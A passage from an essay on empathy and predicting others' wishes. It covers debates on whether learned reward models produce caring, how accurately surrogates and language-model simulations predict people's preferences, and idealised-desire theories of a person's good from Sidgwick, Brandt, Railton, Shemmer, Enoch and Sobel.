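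When you add the fact, her own attitudes should determine how her rating changes. If she were unconcerned by small risks, her rating might fall only to 4, and she would still want the tea. If you work out the drop from your own attitude to risk, you are again imagining yourself in her place.

### Her situation, your standards

Tastes are fairly easy to set aside, because few people think a friend ought to like wine. Standards are harder to set aside. John Wentworth describes his own experience of this in *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind* (2025). People often tell him that he would feel kinder towards others if he put himself in their shoes, but when he tries, he usually feels disgust or disappointment.

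One of Wentworth's examples is a comic video in which a woman complains of a relentless pressure in her head. The man beside her points out that there is a nail in her forehead, and she tells him to stop trying to fix things and listen. Wentworth writes that in her place he would get rid of the nail at once, and that he would be disgusted with himself if he behaved as she does. His other example is a machine learning project at college, where he did most of the work. His teammates were clever enough, but he was the only one who had studied the subject, and in their position he would at least have watched some lectures before the semester began. He gets along with people by not imagining himself in their position, and thinks of them "kind of like cute cats".

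The person Wentworth imagines has the woman's nail and behaviour but his own standards. The woman in the video isn't like this, since she shows no sign of being disgusted with herself. One commenter similarly argued that unusual people gain little from imagining how they would feel if they were physically in someone else's position, and have to take account of that person's real psychology. The commenter wasn't sure that doing so would produce kindness, but thought it was probably a precondition. Another, ekaterimburgo735, said Wentworth was projecting his own frame of reference onto people and then looking down on them for not sharing it.

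In answer to the point about differing values, Wentworth said that he notices the differences through empathy and is then disgusted or disappointed by the values he finds. This answer has merit, because you can know exactly what someone values without admiring it. If he has understood that the woman wants company more than relief, his model of her may be accurate. But then the disgust is his reaction to the model, and he learns nothing from it about what it is like to be her.

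Another reply is that Wentworth stopped too early, and should keep asking where the woman's values came from until he can say that, with her history, he would leave the nail in too. Similarly, a new calculator that doesn't work is infuriating until you find that it has no batteries, and then it is hard to go on thinking that it should work. The commenter who suggested this also claimed that negative feelings in general come from mistaken expectations. Someone else objected that a mother grieves for her dying daughter even when every doctor has told her what to expect. I find the objection stronger than the theory, but the advice to keep asking doesn't depend on the theory. If you know why the woman leaves the nail in, you can better guess what she would say if somebody explained it to her.

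She might still be very glad to have the nail out, in which case Wentworth's projection would be a poor prediction of what she asks for but a good guess at her considered wish, like the child's answer about Fred's box. That depends on whether she hasn't grasped that the nail is causing the pressure, or understands this and wants sympathy first. Wentworth can't tell these cases apart by his method, because he would pull out the nail in both.

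### Understanding someone without caring about them

Someone can accurately model a person's feelings without being nice to them. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default*, an essay discussed below, describes coming from behind to win a strategy game, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. The commenter does sometimes feel sorry for an outmatched opponent, but that pity also differs from what the opponent is feeling. Predicting a person's wishes doesn't require caring about them, though caring matters a great deal in some accounts of what is good for a person, such as Stephen Darwall's.

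Understanding other minds and caring about them might still come together in practice. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that creatures with brains like ours start to care about others by default. By "empathy" he means feeling and responding to other people's emotions as if they were your own, which is closer to what I have been calling sympathy or care. He thinks modelling other minds is a separate skill, which any good enough learner will pick up because it helps with prediction. His example of modelling without empathy is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would be extremely good at working out which actions serve its goals. AIXI could simulate your mind perfectly to exploit you, and feel nothing if you suffered.

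His argument starts from the premise that the brain gets only a few simple signals of what is good or bad for it, such as the taste of food or the pain of a burn, but has a very detailed picture of the world. It can't try every situation to see how rewarding each one is, so it learns a *reward model*, which predicts the reward of a new situation from past ones.

The picture of the world also has to be efficient. If the brain stored "a burnt hand" separately for oneself and for others, and did the same with every other idea, it would need at least twice the space and twice the experience to learn from. Using much of the same representation for both avoids this. Someone else's burnt hand is then represented much like one's own, and because the reward model gives similar rewards to similar things, it marks both as bad. An animal that gets rewards only for its own comfort could therefore come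 to dislike another animal's pain.

If this is right, animals should care more about others the more similar they are, and caring should be common among mammals. Millidge finds evidence for both. People feel more for members of their own group and for species closer to ours, and rats will refuse to pull a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat. The usual view, that caring evolved because it helps animals cooperate, also predicts favouritism towards one's own group, so this is only weak evidence against it. Millidge also describes a brain-imaging study that fits his account more closely, in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first responded to suffering on both sides and then suppressed their response to the other side's. But if caring evolved to help animals cooperate, the response could also come first and be suppressed later.

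Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with a comparison between tofu and feta. They look alike, and both are foods you can pick up with a fork, but adults who like tofu don't therefore like feta, because they know that the two taste different. Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. These situations also have something in common, but Byrnes chews, tastes the tofu and gets full only when he eats it himself. A brain has to represent the two situations differently to manage something as basic as eating.

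Since the brain can tell them apart, the reward model can learn to assign them different values. Whenever it predicts a reward from Ahmed's tofu, no reward arrives, and it corrects itself. Suppose that watching Ahmed eat at first makes the brain expect half the pleasure of eating, and that each correction removes a fifth of the remaining expectation. After ten of Ahmed's meals, the brain expects 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 5% of the pleasure. I made up these rates, but any steady correction eventually has the same result. Byrnes says the same is true of comfort and happiness.

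Byrnes grants Millidge two things. A baby that loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, before it learns that other people's hugs don't feel like anything. And some overlap in the representations lasts, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu and your own both use your idea of tofu. Byrnes thinks that evolution may have built on this overlap to produce real sympathy, but that the overlap isn't enough by itself.

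Adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, so something must stop the correction or make up for it. Byrnes had already raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge answered that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may pass the signal to another process that checks whether the person is a friend or an enemy and rewards the feeling accordingly. With this answer, Millidge gives up most of his original claim, because caring now depends on a further mechanism that nobody has described in detail.

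Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that simulation leads directly to sympathy, because we predict people by running their thoughts on our own brains and so end up with similar feelings. Byrnes agrees that such simulations, which he calls "empathetic simulation", are useful and happen by default, but he denies that they bring kind motives with them. A sociopath who sees Ahmed get punched may briefly be reminded of being punched, but he also knows that this punch doesn't hurt him, and he can carry on with his day.

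Millidge hopes that an AI with a learned reward model might come to care about humans in this way if it represents human experiences much as it represents its own. He doesn't offer this as a complete solution. If Byrnes is right, further learning would remove the effect unless the designers acted to preserve it. Neither doubts that a machine could model people well without caring about them. Such a machine might know which box Fred wants but have no inclination to give it to him.

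### The mistakes that a good simulation copies

Suppose, however, that the helper does care about Fred and simulates him perfectly. The simulated Fred asks for box A, just as the real one did, because perfect empathy gets M right but leaves C empty. A helper who already has Fred's request therefore learns nothing from the simulation about which box to hand over.

Better empathy makes this worse in one respect, because it reproduces errors that a cruder model would miss. A faithful simulation of the student with the reversed bets would give the same conflicting answers, and a faithful simulation of someone who had just fallen for the card trick would explain a choice that person never made.

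The simulation is still useful because it can show where the mistake is. If you have followed Fred's reasoning from the inside, you know that his request depends on one false belief, and that he would drop the request if he lost that belief. You had to keep your own knowledge of the diamond out of the simulation to predict Fred, but you have to add it to help him, while still leaving out your taste in drinks and your views on people with nails in their heads.

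Smith met this difficulty in his opening chapter. He describes someone who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his misery. We pity him, but we can't be copying his feelings, because he isn't unhappy. Smith concludes that the pity comes from what we would feel if we were in the same condition and could still look at it with our present reason and judgment, which he admits is perhaps impossible. The person we imagine has the madman's life but a sound mind, so we have already improved him in a way we chose ourselves.

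## How accurately people and machines predict another person's wishes

Whatever method a helper uses to imagine an improved version of a person, the result depends on how well the helper understood the real person. Hospitals are a good place to measure this understanding, because relatives there often have to guess what a patient wants. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors ask the next of kin, or someone the patient named in advance, what the patient would have chosen.

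*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed the studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. Each study described imaginary illnesses to patients who could still answer for themselves. In one scenario, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine. Patients said which treatments they would want, and their relatives separately predicted the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) reports that the evidence covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient would need to stay alive.

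Relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time, and people chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, according to the summary in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019). The studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) have a similar median accuracy, 71%, but their results range from 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, with 60 pairs, relatives were right 17% of the time in one scenario and 97% in another.

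The 2019 paper cites a study in which 78% of these stand-ins, whom doctors call surrogates, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which family members did better when researchers told them to decide as the patient would. Without that instruction, some relatives were probably choosing what they thought was best for the patient, so some of their wrong answers may not be failed predictions.

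### Knowing the patient and knowing the majority

A figure like 68% means little until one knows how easy the questions were. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers put imaginary strokes to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In the first scenario, the patient could have tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. The answers were:

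| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 of 200 cases (96%). But 195 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right in 97.5% of cases. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if somebody shuffled the surrogates' predictions and dealt them out to the patients at random:

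κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. The observed agreement was 0.96, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another scenario, about joining one kind of drug trial, kappa was −0.02. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time over all four scenarios, but that figure isn't corrected for chance.

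The stranger would also have been more accurate than the surrogates in the second scenario (90.5% to 87%) and the third (78.5% to 74%). The comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates, because the stranger has to know what most patients want, and the surrogates hadn't seen a survey. But it suggests surveying patients and using the results. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a tool, the *patient preference predictor*, which uses what similar patients say they want to estimate what a particular patient would want.

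A predictor like this will do well on average and badly for unusual patients. In the first stroke scenario, it would have been wrong about all five people who didn't want the drug. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model that learns from the patient's own words and so could in principle identify those five. To show that it works, its designers would need it to predict patients' wishes more accurately than both the majority answer and the relatives do.

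In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 people who had made decisions for a patient what they thought of using such predictors. Twenty-one supported it. The other five wouldn't use a predictor, because they had decided by what was best for the patient rather than by what the patient would have chosen. Many supporters still thought the surrogate should determine how to reach the decision. Participants also worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Researchers can test for such bias by comparing the predictors' accuracy across groups.

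### Imagining compared with asking

The surrogates in most of these studies could use any method they liked. Most people would expect them to do better if they deliberately imagined being the patient, as simulation theorists describe. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described some planned tests to 336 people, and 68% predicted that participants who put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate than participants with no instructions.

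Across 24 experiments, imagining being another person did not consistently help people judge that person more accurately. In fifteen of the experiments, participants saw strangers in photographs or videos and judged what emotion a face showed, whether a smile was fake or whether a speaker was lying. Those who imagined being the stranger took longer, reported trying harder and scored slightly worse overall. In the other nine, imagining also didn't help people predict the tastes or opinions of somebody they had at least met, often their husband, wife or partner.

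Imagining being the other person did help with one puzzle, much like Fred's boxes. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to the red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in the red container first. In one experiment, the average estimate was 39% among those given no instructions and 28% among those who imagined being Vicki. The mistake in this puzzle is always to assume that Vicki knows what you know, so any reminder that she has a different point of view moves the answer in the right direction. When you predict a partner's opinions, however, you don't know which of your own views to set aside.

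Eyal and colleagues also recorded the predictors' own answers, which shows how closely their predictions resembled their own views. The table gives correlations for participants with no special instructions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the other set of answers, and 0 would mean that there was no such relation.

| Task | With the other person's real answers | With the predictor's own answers |
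|---|---|---|
| Activities, couples | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Opinions, couples | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Films, strangers | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Art, strangers | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Jokes, strangers | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Predictions were closer to the other person's answers than to the predictor's own only for activities, such as bowling or washing up. Perhaps this is because couples see each other doing these things but may never have discussed whether the police should use whatever force is necessary.

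Leaning towards your own preferences when predicting your partner's can be sensible, because couples tend to agree. Eyal and colleagues cite an older study of married couples, who would have predicted each other better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them about everything. For example, if you and your partner would give the same answer to 14 of 20 yes-or-no questions, you get 14 right by copying your own answers. If you instead try to imagine being your partner and change six answers, with no idea which ones to change, you spoil 4.2 correct answers and repair 1.8 wrong ones on average, which leaves 11.6 right.

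In one experiment on couples' opinions, participants who imagined being their partner seem to have relied less on their own views without finding anything better to rely on. The correlation between their predictions and their own views fell from 0.57 to 0.37, while the correlation with their partner's real views went from 0.48 to 0.46. This was by far the clearest fall in that first correlation, but across all the experiments that measured it, the fall was small enough to be chance.

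In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues had one member of each of 104 couples predict how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Some of the predictors could question their partners first. Random guessing would get about three of the 20 answers exactly right.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
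| Whatever they thought best | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote for five minutes about a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked their partner about all 20 statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped, but people who had just heard their partner's opinion on every statement still got more than half of the numbers wrong. Partners had given their opinions in words, and "I mostly agree" could be a 1 or a 2. Two further groups asked about only half of the statements. They did as well on those as the people who had asked about everything, but no better than the uninstructed group on the rest. The questionnaire's statements had little to do with one another, so one answer gave few clues to the next.

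This may help to explain a puzzling result. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that talking about end-of-life care beforehand may not make surrogates noticeably more accurate, and mainly makes them less likely to say that they don't know. A patient who has told her husband "no machines" hasn't told him whether she would accept a week on a ventilator to get over pneumonia. This explanation is only a guess, and not every study has found the same result. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs in the dementia review, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

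In every group, the partners making predictions thought they had done far better than they had, and those who felt surer weren't reliably more accurate. The 2019 paper on life stories describes a similar problem among African-American dialysis patients. Only 35% of them had the end-of-life goals their surrogates believed they had, and how confident the surrogates felt had little to do with whether they were right.

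### Simulating a thousand people

A language model can draw on everything someone says in a two-hour conversation when it answers a question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer asked them for their life stories and their views on current issues, and followed up on their answers. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

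For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript and told it to answer the survey as that person. On 177 survey questions, the model's answer matched the participant's 69% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% for relatives, because the survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average and hardly any concerned life and death.

Participants matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's consistency. This avoids penalising the model for failing to predict answers that the person wouldn't have repeated. For example, if a model agrees with someone on 68% of questions, and that person agrees with their own earlier answers on 80%, the score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The average score in the 2024 paper was also 0.85.

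This does not mean that the predictions were 85% right, or that they went 85% of the way from ignorance to perfect knowledge. The later version of the study, which Park and colleagues have retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, shows the second point most clearly. They used a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages.

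| Basis for the prediction | Agreement | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A few demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, already scores 0.75. The last column shows how much of the gap between that score and self-consistency each method closes. A two-hour interview lets the model close half of it. This is a substantial gain, far larger than age, sex, race and politics provide, but smaller than a score of 0.87 suggests.

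Self-consistency is also not a true ceiling on accuracy, because people who are equally consistent can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose that every question has two options, and that a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time. They will agree with themselves on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 80% when p is about 0.887. Someone who knew the person's usual answers would therefore be right 88.7% of the time and score 1.11 (88.7/80), and a model that was right 68% of the time would have reached 77% of the possible accuracy. If the person is instead certain about 60% of the questions and tosses a coin for the others, they still agree with themselves 80% of the time, but no predictor can expect to beat 80%.

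The score also depends on the time between the two surveys. For 108 of the 131 questions that Park and colleagues could compare, people were more consistent over two weeks than other researchers had found over years. A longer interval would therefore tend to lower the measured consistency, and dividing accuracy by that lower figure would give the same predictions a higher score.

The newer version also corrects a claim in the older one. In 2024, models given the interview did better than models given the person's other survey answers. With the 2026 model, the two did equally well, and having both was better than having either alone. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since the model still reached 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed four fifths of each transcript. The transcript directly contains the answer to about one survey question in ten, and evidence the model can reason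 from for about four in ten more. If a participant mentions being at college full time, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a boss. This inference is closer to what philosophers call theory than to what they call simulation, because it uses general knowledge about students.

### Twins that resemble each other

Other researchers call such simulations *digital twins*. They can be built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Its creators reported that the twins predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of new, preregistered studies on the same people and their twins. They found that the twins were too much alike, fell back on stereotypes, represented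 some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved too rationally.

The first of these faults matters most when predicting what one particular person wants. Park and colleagues checked for it by adding a generic simulation, a model given no information about the person. The simulation given only demographic facts captured very little of the individual. For 200 participants, it agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The simulation given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

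Richer information also narrowed some of the gaps in accuracy between groups, which bears on the surrogates' worry about minorities. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education was 6.9 percentage points with demographic facts alone and 2.7 points with interviews and surveys together. But interviews alone widened the gap for race by 1.8 points, and the combined method predicted people less evenly across levels of religious attendance than demographic facts did. The study predicted survey answers from people who had agreed to a long study, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison for treatment decisions. Park and two colleagues from the study later founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, which is another reason to want independent tests.

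### From reports to choices and changes of mind

Knowing what people said about themselves helped much less in predicting what they did in the games, where they decided, for example, how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger or whether to trust a partner with it. Park and colleagues measured the average error in predicting these choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing at random gave an error of 0.39, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulation with demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and the one with the interview and surveys had 0.29. None of the simulations was more than slightly better than predicting the average choice.

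The simulations tended to predict that people would keep more of the money than they did. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the participants' own responses was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone, much like the stranger who says yes for every stroke patient. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The gap between what people say they prefer and what they choose is an old problem, and it carries over to a model built mostly from what they say.

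Extrapolation is harder still, because it requires predicting how a person's answer would change if the person were changed. Five experiments in the same study come a little closer to testing this. Each participant saw one of two or more versions of a situation. In one experiment, the versions differed in whether somebody seemed to have caused harm on purpose, and participants judged the harm. The researchers could then compare the effect of the change on real people's answers with its effect on the simulated people's answers.

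The best-informed simulations exaggerated these effects by a factor of about five, and those with only demographic facts by a factor of about eight. One reason is that researchers measure the size of an effect relative to the ordinary spread of answers, and simulated people's answers vary too little. The simulations ranked the effects roughly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92 between the simulated and real sizes, although five experiments are too few to be confident of this. Such a model might correctly predict that news about St John's wort would bother your friend more than news about the brand of tea, but overestimate how much it would bother her and predict that she would refuse tea she would actually drink.

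Except for the games, all the accuracy figures for people and machines come from comparing a prediction with the person's own report. A model that predicts that Fred will ask for box A is scored as correct, while one that answers "B", the box he really wants, is scored as wrong. The student with the reversed bets would look consistent on a retest, and a model would score highest by reproducing both halves of his contradiction. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out the further problem that nobody can find out what treatment patients want while they are incapacitated, so researchers have to rely on what people say beforehand.

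To score an extrapolation, one would have to predict what a person will want after learning something, then teach it to them and ask what they want. Deliberative polls, in which people study and discuss an issue before answering again, could supply the answers. The obvious new baseline is the prediction that people will keep their first answer, which was right about 80% of the time over two weeks in Park's survey. To beat it, a model would have to predict who will change their minds and what their new answers will be.

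## Extrapolating by idealisation

A helper who can predict how a person would change their mind still has to decide which changes to respect. Your friend might go off tea because she learns about the herb in it, because she has a cold and can't taste anything, or because an advert makes her want cola. A good enough model could predict all three changes, but most people would trust her wishes more after she learned about the herb, and not after the cold or the advert. Idealisation needs an account of why learning about the herb is different and which other changes resemble it.

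Philosophers have done most of this work while trying to define what is good for a person. According to the relevant theories, called *subjectivist*, a thing is good for you because you want it. Subjectivists then have to explain which of your wants count.

### Three definitions

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes how the definitions grew to meet objections. On the simplest definition, something is good for you if you want it. This fails when you want a strong drug and don't know its long-term effects. So perhaps something is good for you if you would want it once you had full information about it. But you might not understand the information, or might reason badly with it. And to choose between two films, you need to know how each would affect you, which only someone who has seen them can know. So the list of changes, C, grows to include information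 about every life open to you, the ability to understand it, experience of each of those lives, and skill in choosing means to your ends.

Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton each drew up this list differently. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes a passage in which Sidgwick equates the desirable with what someone would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining it. You can know that a job ends at four in the morning without having imagined how the wait for the bus would feel, and Sidgwick's forecast has to include that feeling. He also has the person suppose that they could get the thing by their own efforts, so a wish isn't excluded merely because it seems hopeless.

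In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives or arises from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a man who was once bitten by a dog wants to avoid his neighbour's old spaniel. He pictures, again and again, that the spaniel is friendly and has no teeth. If his wish to avoid it goes away, the wish was irrational, but if it persists however often he does this, it counts as rational. This is an odd result, since the wish may persist only because his fear is deep-seated.

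Railton (1986) defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in thinking or in choosing means to his ends.

| | Changes to the person (C) | Question (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | A complete forecast of every course open to them, felt as well as known | What do you want now? |
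| Brandt | Vivid and repeated exposure to the established facts | What do you want now? |
| Railton | Full and vivid information, and no errors of thinking or of choosing means | What do you want your actual self to want? |

Murphy (1999) points out that only Railton asks for a want about a want, and that Brandt requires knowledge of established facts where the others require perfect or full information. A man who wanted to take up cigarettes in 1900, before anyone had established that they cause cancer, might still have wanted to after Brandt's treatment, but full information would probably have ended his wish. Brandt's version is easier to carry out, though, since a helper can look up only what people have established.

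### Why the ideal self gives advice

We can't just find out what an ideal Fred wants and say that the same things are good for the real one, though that would be simpler than Railton's seemingly roundabout question. Suppose, for example, that the diamond is worth $1,000 to Fred, that he still thinks it is in A, and that for $1 he may look inside the boxes before choosing.

| What Fred does | What he gains |
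|---|---|
| Takes A without looking | $0 |
| Looks, then takes B | $999 |
| Takes B without looking | $1,000 |

The ideal Fred knows where the diamond is, so he doesn't want to look, since looking would cost him a dollar and teach him nothing. If the real Fred's good is whatever the ideal Fred wants, looking isn't good for the real Fred. But the real Fred needs to look, because otherwise he will take A and get nothing.

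This mistake is called the *conditional fallacy*, a name from a 1978 paper by the philosopher Robert Shope. A theory commits it when it explains something about a person by what would be true in an imagined situation that removes the thing to be explained. Fred needs to look because he is ignorant, so imagining an ideal Fred who isn't ignorant removes that need.

Changes other than added knowledge can have the same effect. If someone is trying to stop drinking, their ideal self never gives in to temptation and could happily spend an evening in the pub drinking lemonade, but the real person had better stay at home. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose ideal self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The ideal self would like to tackle a complicated problem, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

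Railton avoids the fallacy by having the ideal Fred consider the real Fred's situation, including his ignorance, and say what he wants the real Fred to want. The ideal Fred will want him to want to look in the boxes. The real Fred now consults his ideal self instead of imitating him. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, puts the question as "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?"

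The repair isn't quite complete. Strictly, the ideal Fred should prefer the real Fred to want box B straight away, on a hunch, and save the dollar. We get the sensible answer only if we add that Fred won't come to want B without some reason. Railton's phrase about the person's "present situation" presumably covers this, but it leaves open which of Fred's limitations the advisor has to accept. For example, if the advisor must accept Fred's ignorance, it is unclear whether he must also accept that Fred never listens to advice.

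An advisor also has to be on Fred's side. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own sake, so his desire doesn't show us what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if the ideal Fred wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the real Fred, we would think he had a perverse wish to see the real Fred suffer, not that hard work was good for the real Fred.

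The obvious remedy, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in another remedy, on which the ideal self wants for the real self whatever he wants for himself, except anything the real self wouldn't enjoy. An ideal self with a trained palate might leave out fancy wine, because the real self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But to judge this, he already needs an idea of pleasure and well-being.

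Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be reasonable, and that the advisor must in principle be able to justify it to the real person, or to somebody whom that person has good reason to trust. Suppose the ideal Fred undergoes a religious conversion, which his information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the real Fred to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the real Fred to convert, even if he heard that his ideal self wanted it, and Shemmer thinks this limits what the ideal Fred can justifiably want for him. The requirement rules out much arbitrary advice. But Shemmer concludes that what remains doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being, so we must give up either the theory or the ordinary idea.

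### A good that can move the person

Many philosophers have held on to such theories despite these difficulties. Loeb's explanation is that the theories seem to satisfy two strong intuitions at once. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be able to motivate that person. If opera would bore Fred however well he came to know it, it is strange to insist that opera is good for him. The epistemological intuition is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. The thirsty man's motives, for example, improve when he learns that his glass contains poison.

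A theory based on actual desires easily satisfies the motivational intuition, but it has to count the thirsty man's desire to drink what is in fact poison. A fixed list of things that are good for everyone can leave out the poison, but it might include things the person doesn't care about, such as opera. Informed desires seem to avoid both problems, since they take account of the facts and still come from the person's own motives. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that wouldn't be "intolerably alienating" to that person, and thought informed desires would provide it.

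The longer the list of changes, the harder it is to satisfy both intuitions. One sentence about the poison would make the thirsty man put down his glass. But the labourer would need years of study before a theorem could move him, and he may not care today what he would want by then.

Like Sobel, Rosati doubts that anyone could be fully informed. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati considers a weaker requirement, which is that learning you would want something under the right conditions should move you somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't. But it may not move you, because you may object that the fully informed person isn't really you. Rosati doesn't think this objection always succeeds. If the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made you look for a better view, you can accept its authority without settling whether the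 fully informed person is you. Loeb is more pessimistic, arguing that no single theory can do justice to both intuitions and that philosophers should give up full-information theories.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic doubt, which Sobel sets out before replying to it. If you use a watch to find out the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the time simply were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to do either, since any reading would be correct.

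Subjectivists think that desires make things good for us, much as the imaginary watch makes it four o'clock, so they need to explain why the desires should be improved. People who believe that some things are good whatever anyone wants can easily answer that informed people are better at recognising those things. This answer isn't open to subjectivists, because they deny that there are such independent facts. Enoch suspects that they started with actual desires, noticed cases that embarrassed the theory, and patched it to get rid of them.

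Enoch considers several defences of idealisation. A subjectivist might say that idealised desires give the right verdicts, and that this is reason enough to use them. Enoch replies that we could construct a great many theories that give the right verdicts, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we idealise in ordinary life, since we try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch agrees, but thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that we are discovering an independent fact.

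Enoch allows subjectivists one defence. They may admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement for it. Sobel remarks that many well-known subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, presented their theories this way. If so, Enoch's conclusion counts against fewer subjectivists than it seemed to.

### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel replies that idealisation tracks independent facts about what the options are like, but these facts don't settle whether the options are good. Pineapple tastes a certain way even if you have never tried it. Once you know how it tastes, whether it is a good option depends on whether you like it.

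He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These steps give the taster a more accurate idea of each ice cream. The tester needn't know which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test blind. So we can have good reasons to prefer one procedure over another without already knowing the answer.

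Sobel thinks that subjectivists should want such a procedure anyway. If you want something only because you are mistaken about it, your desire is in a sense for the thing as you falsely imagine it. The philosopher who longs to be a lifeguard and imagines that it pays well is attracted to a job that doesn't exist. If getting what you want is what benefits you, it is natural to require that you want the thing as it really is.

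He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch had argued that nothing else connects a person's good closely enough with the person as they are. He replies that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" isn't appealing to anything alien to the child, and that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat. People also disown some of their actual desires. And he doubts that subjectivists idealise only to make their theory give the right verdicts, because it is so hard to find out what a fully informed person would want.

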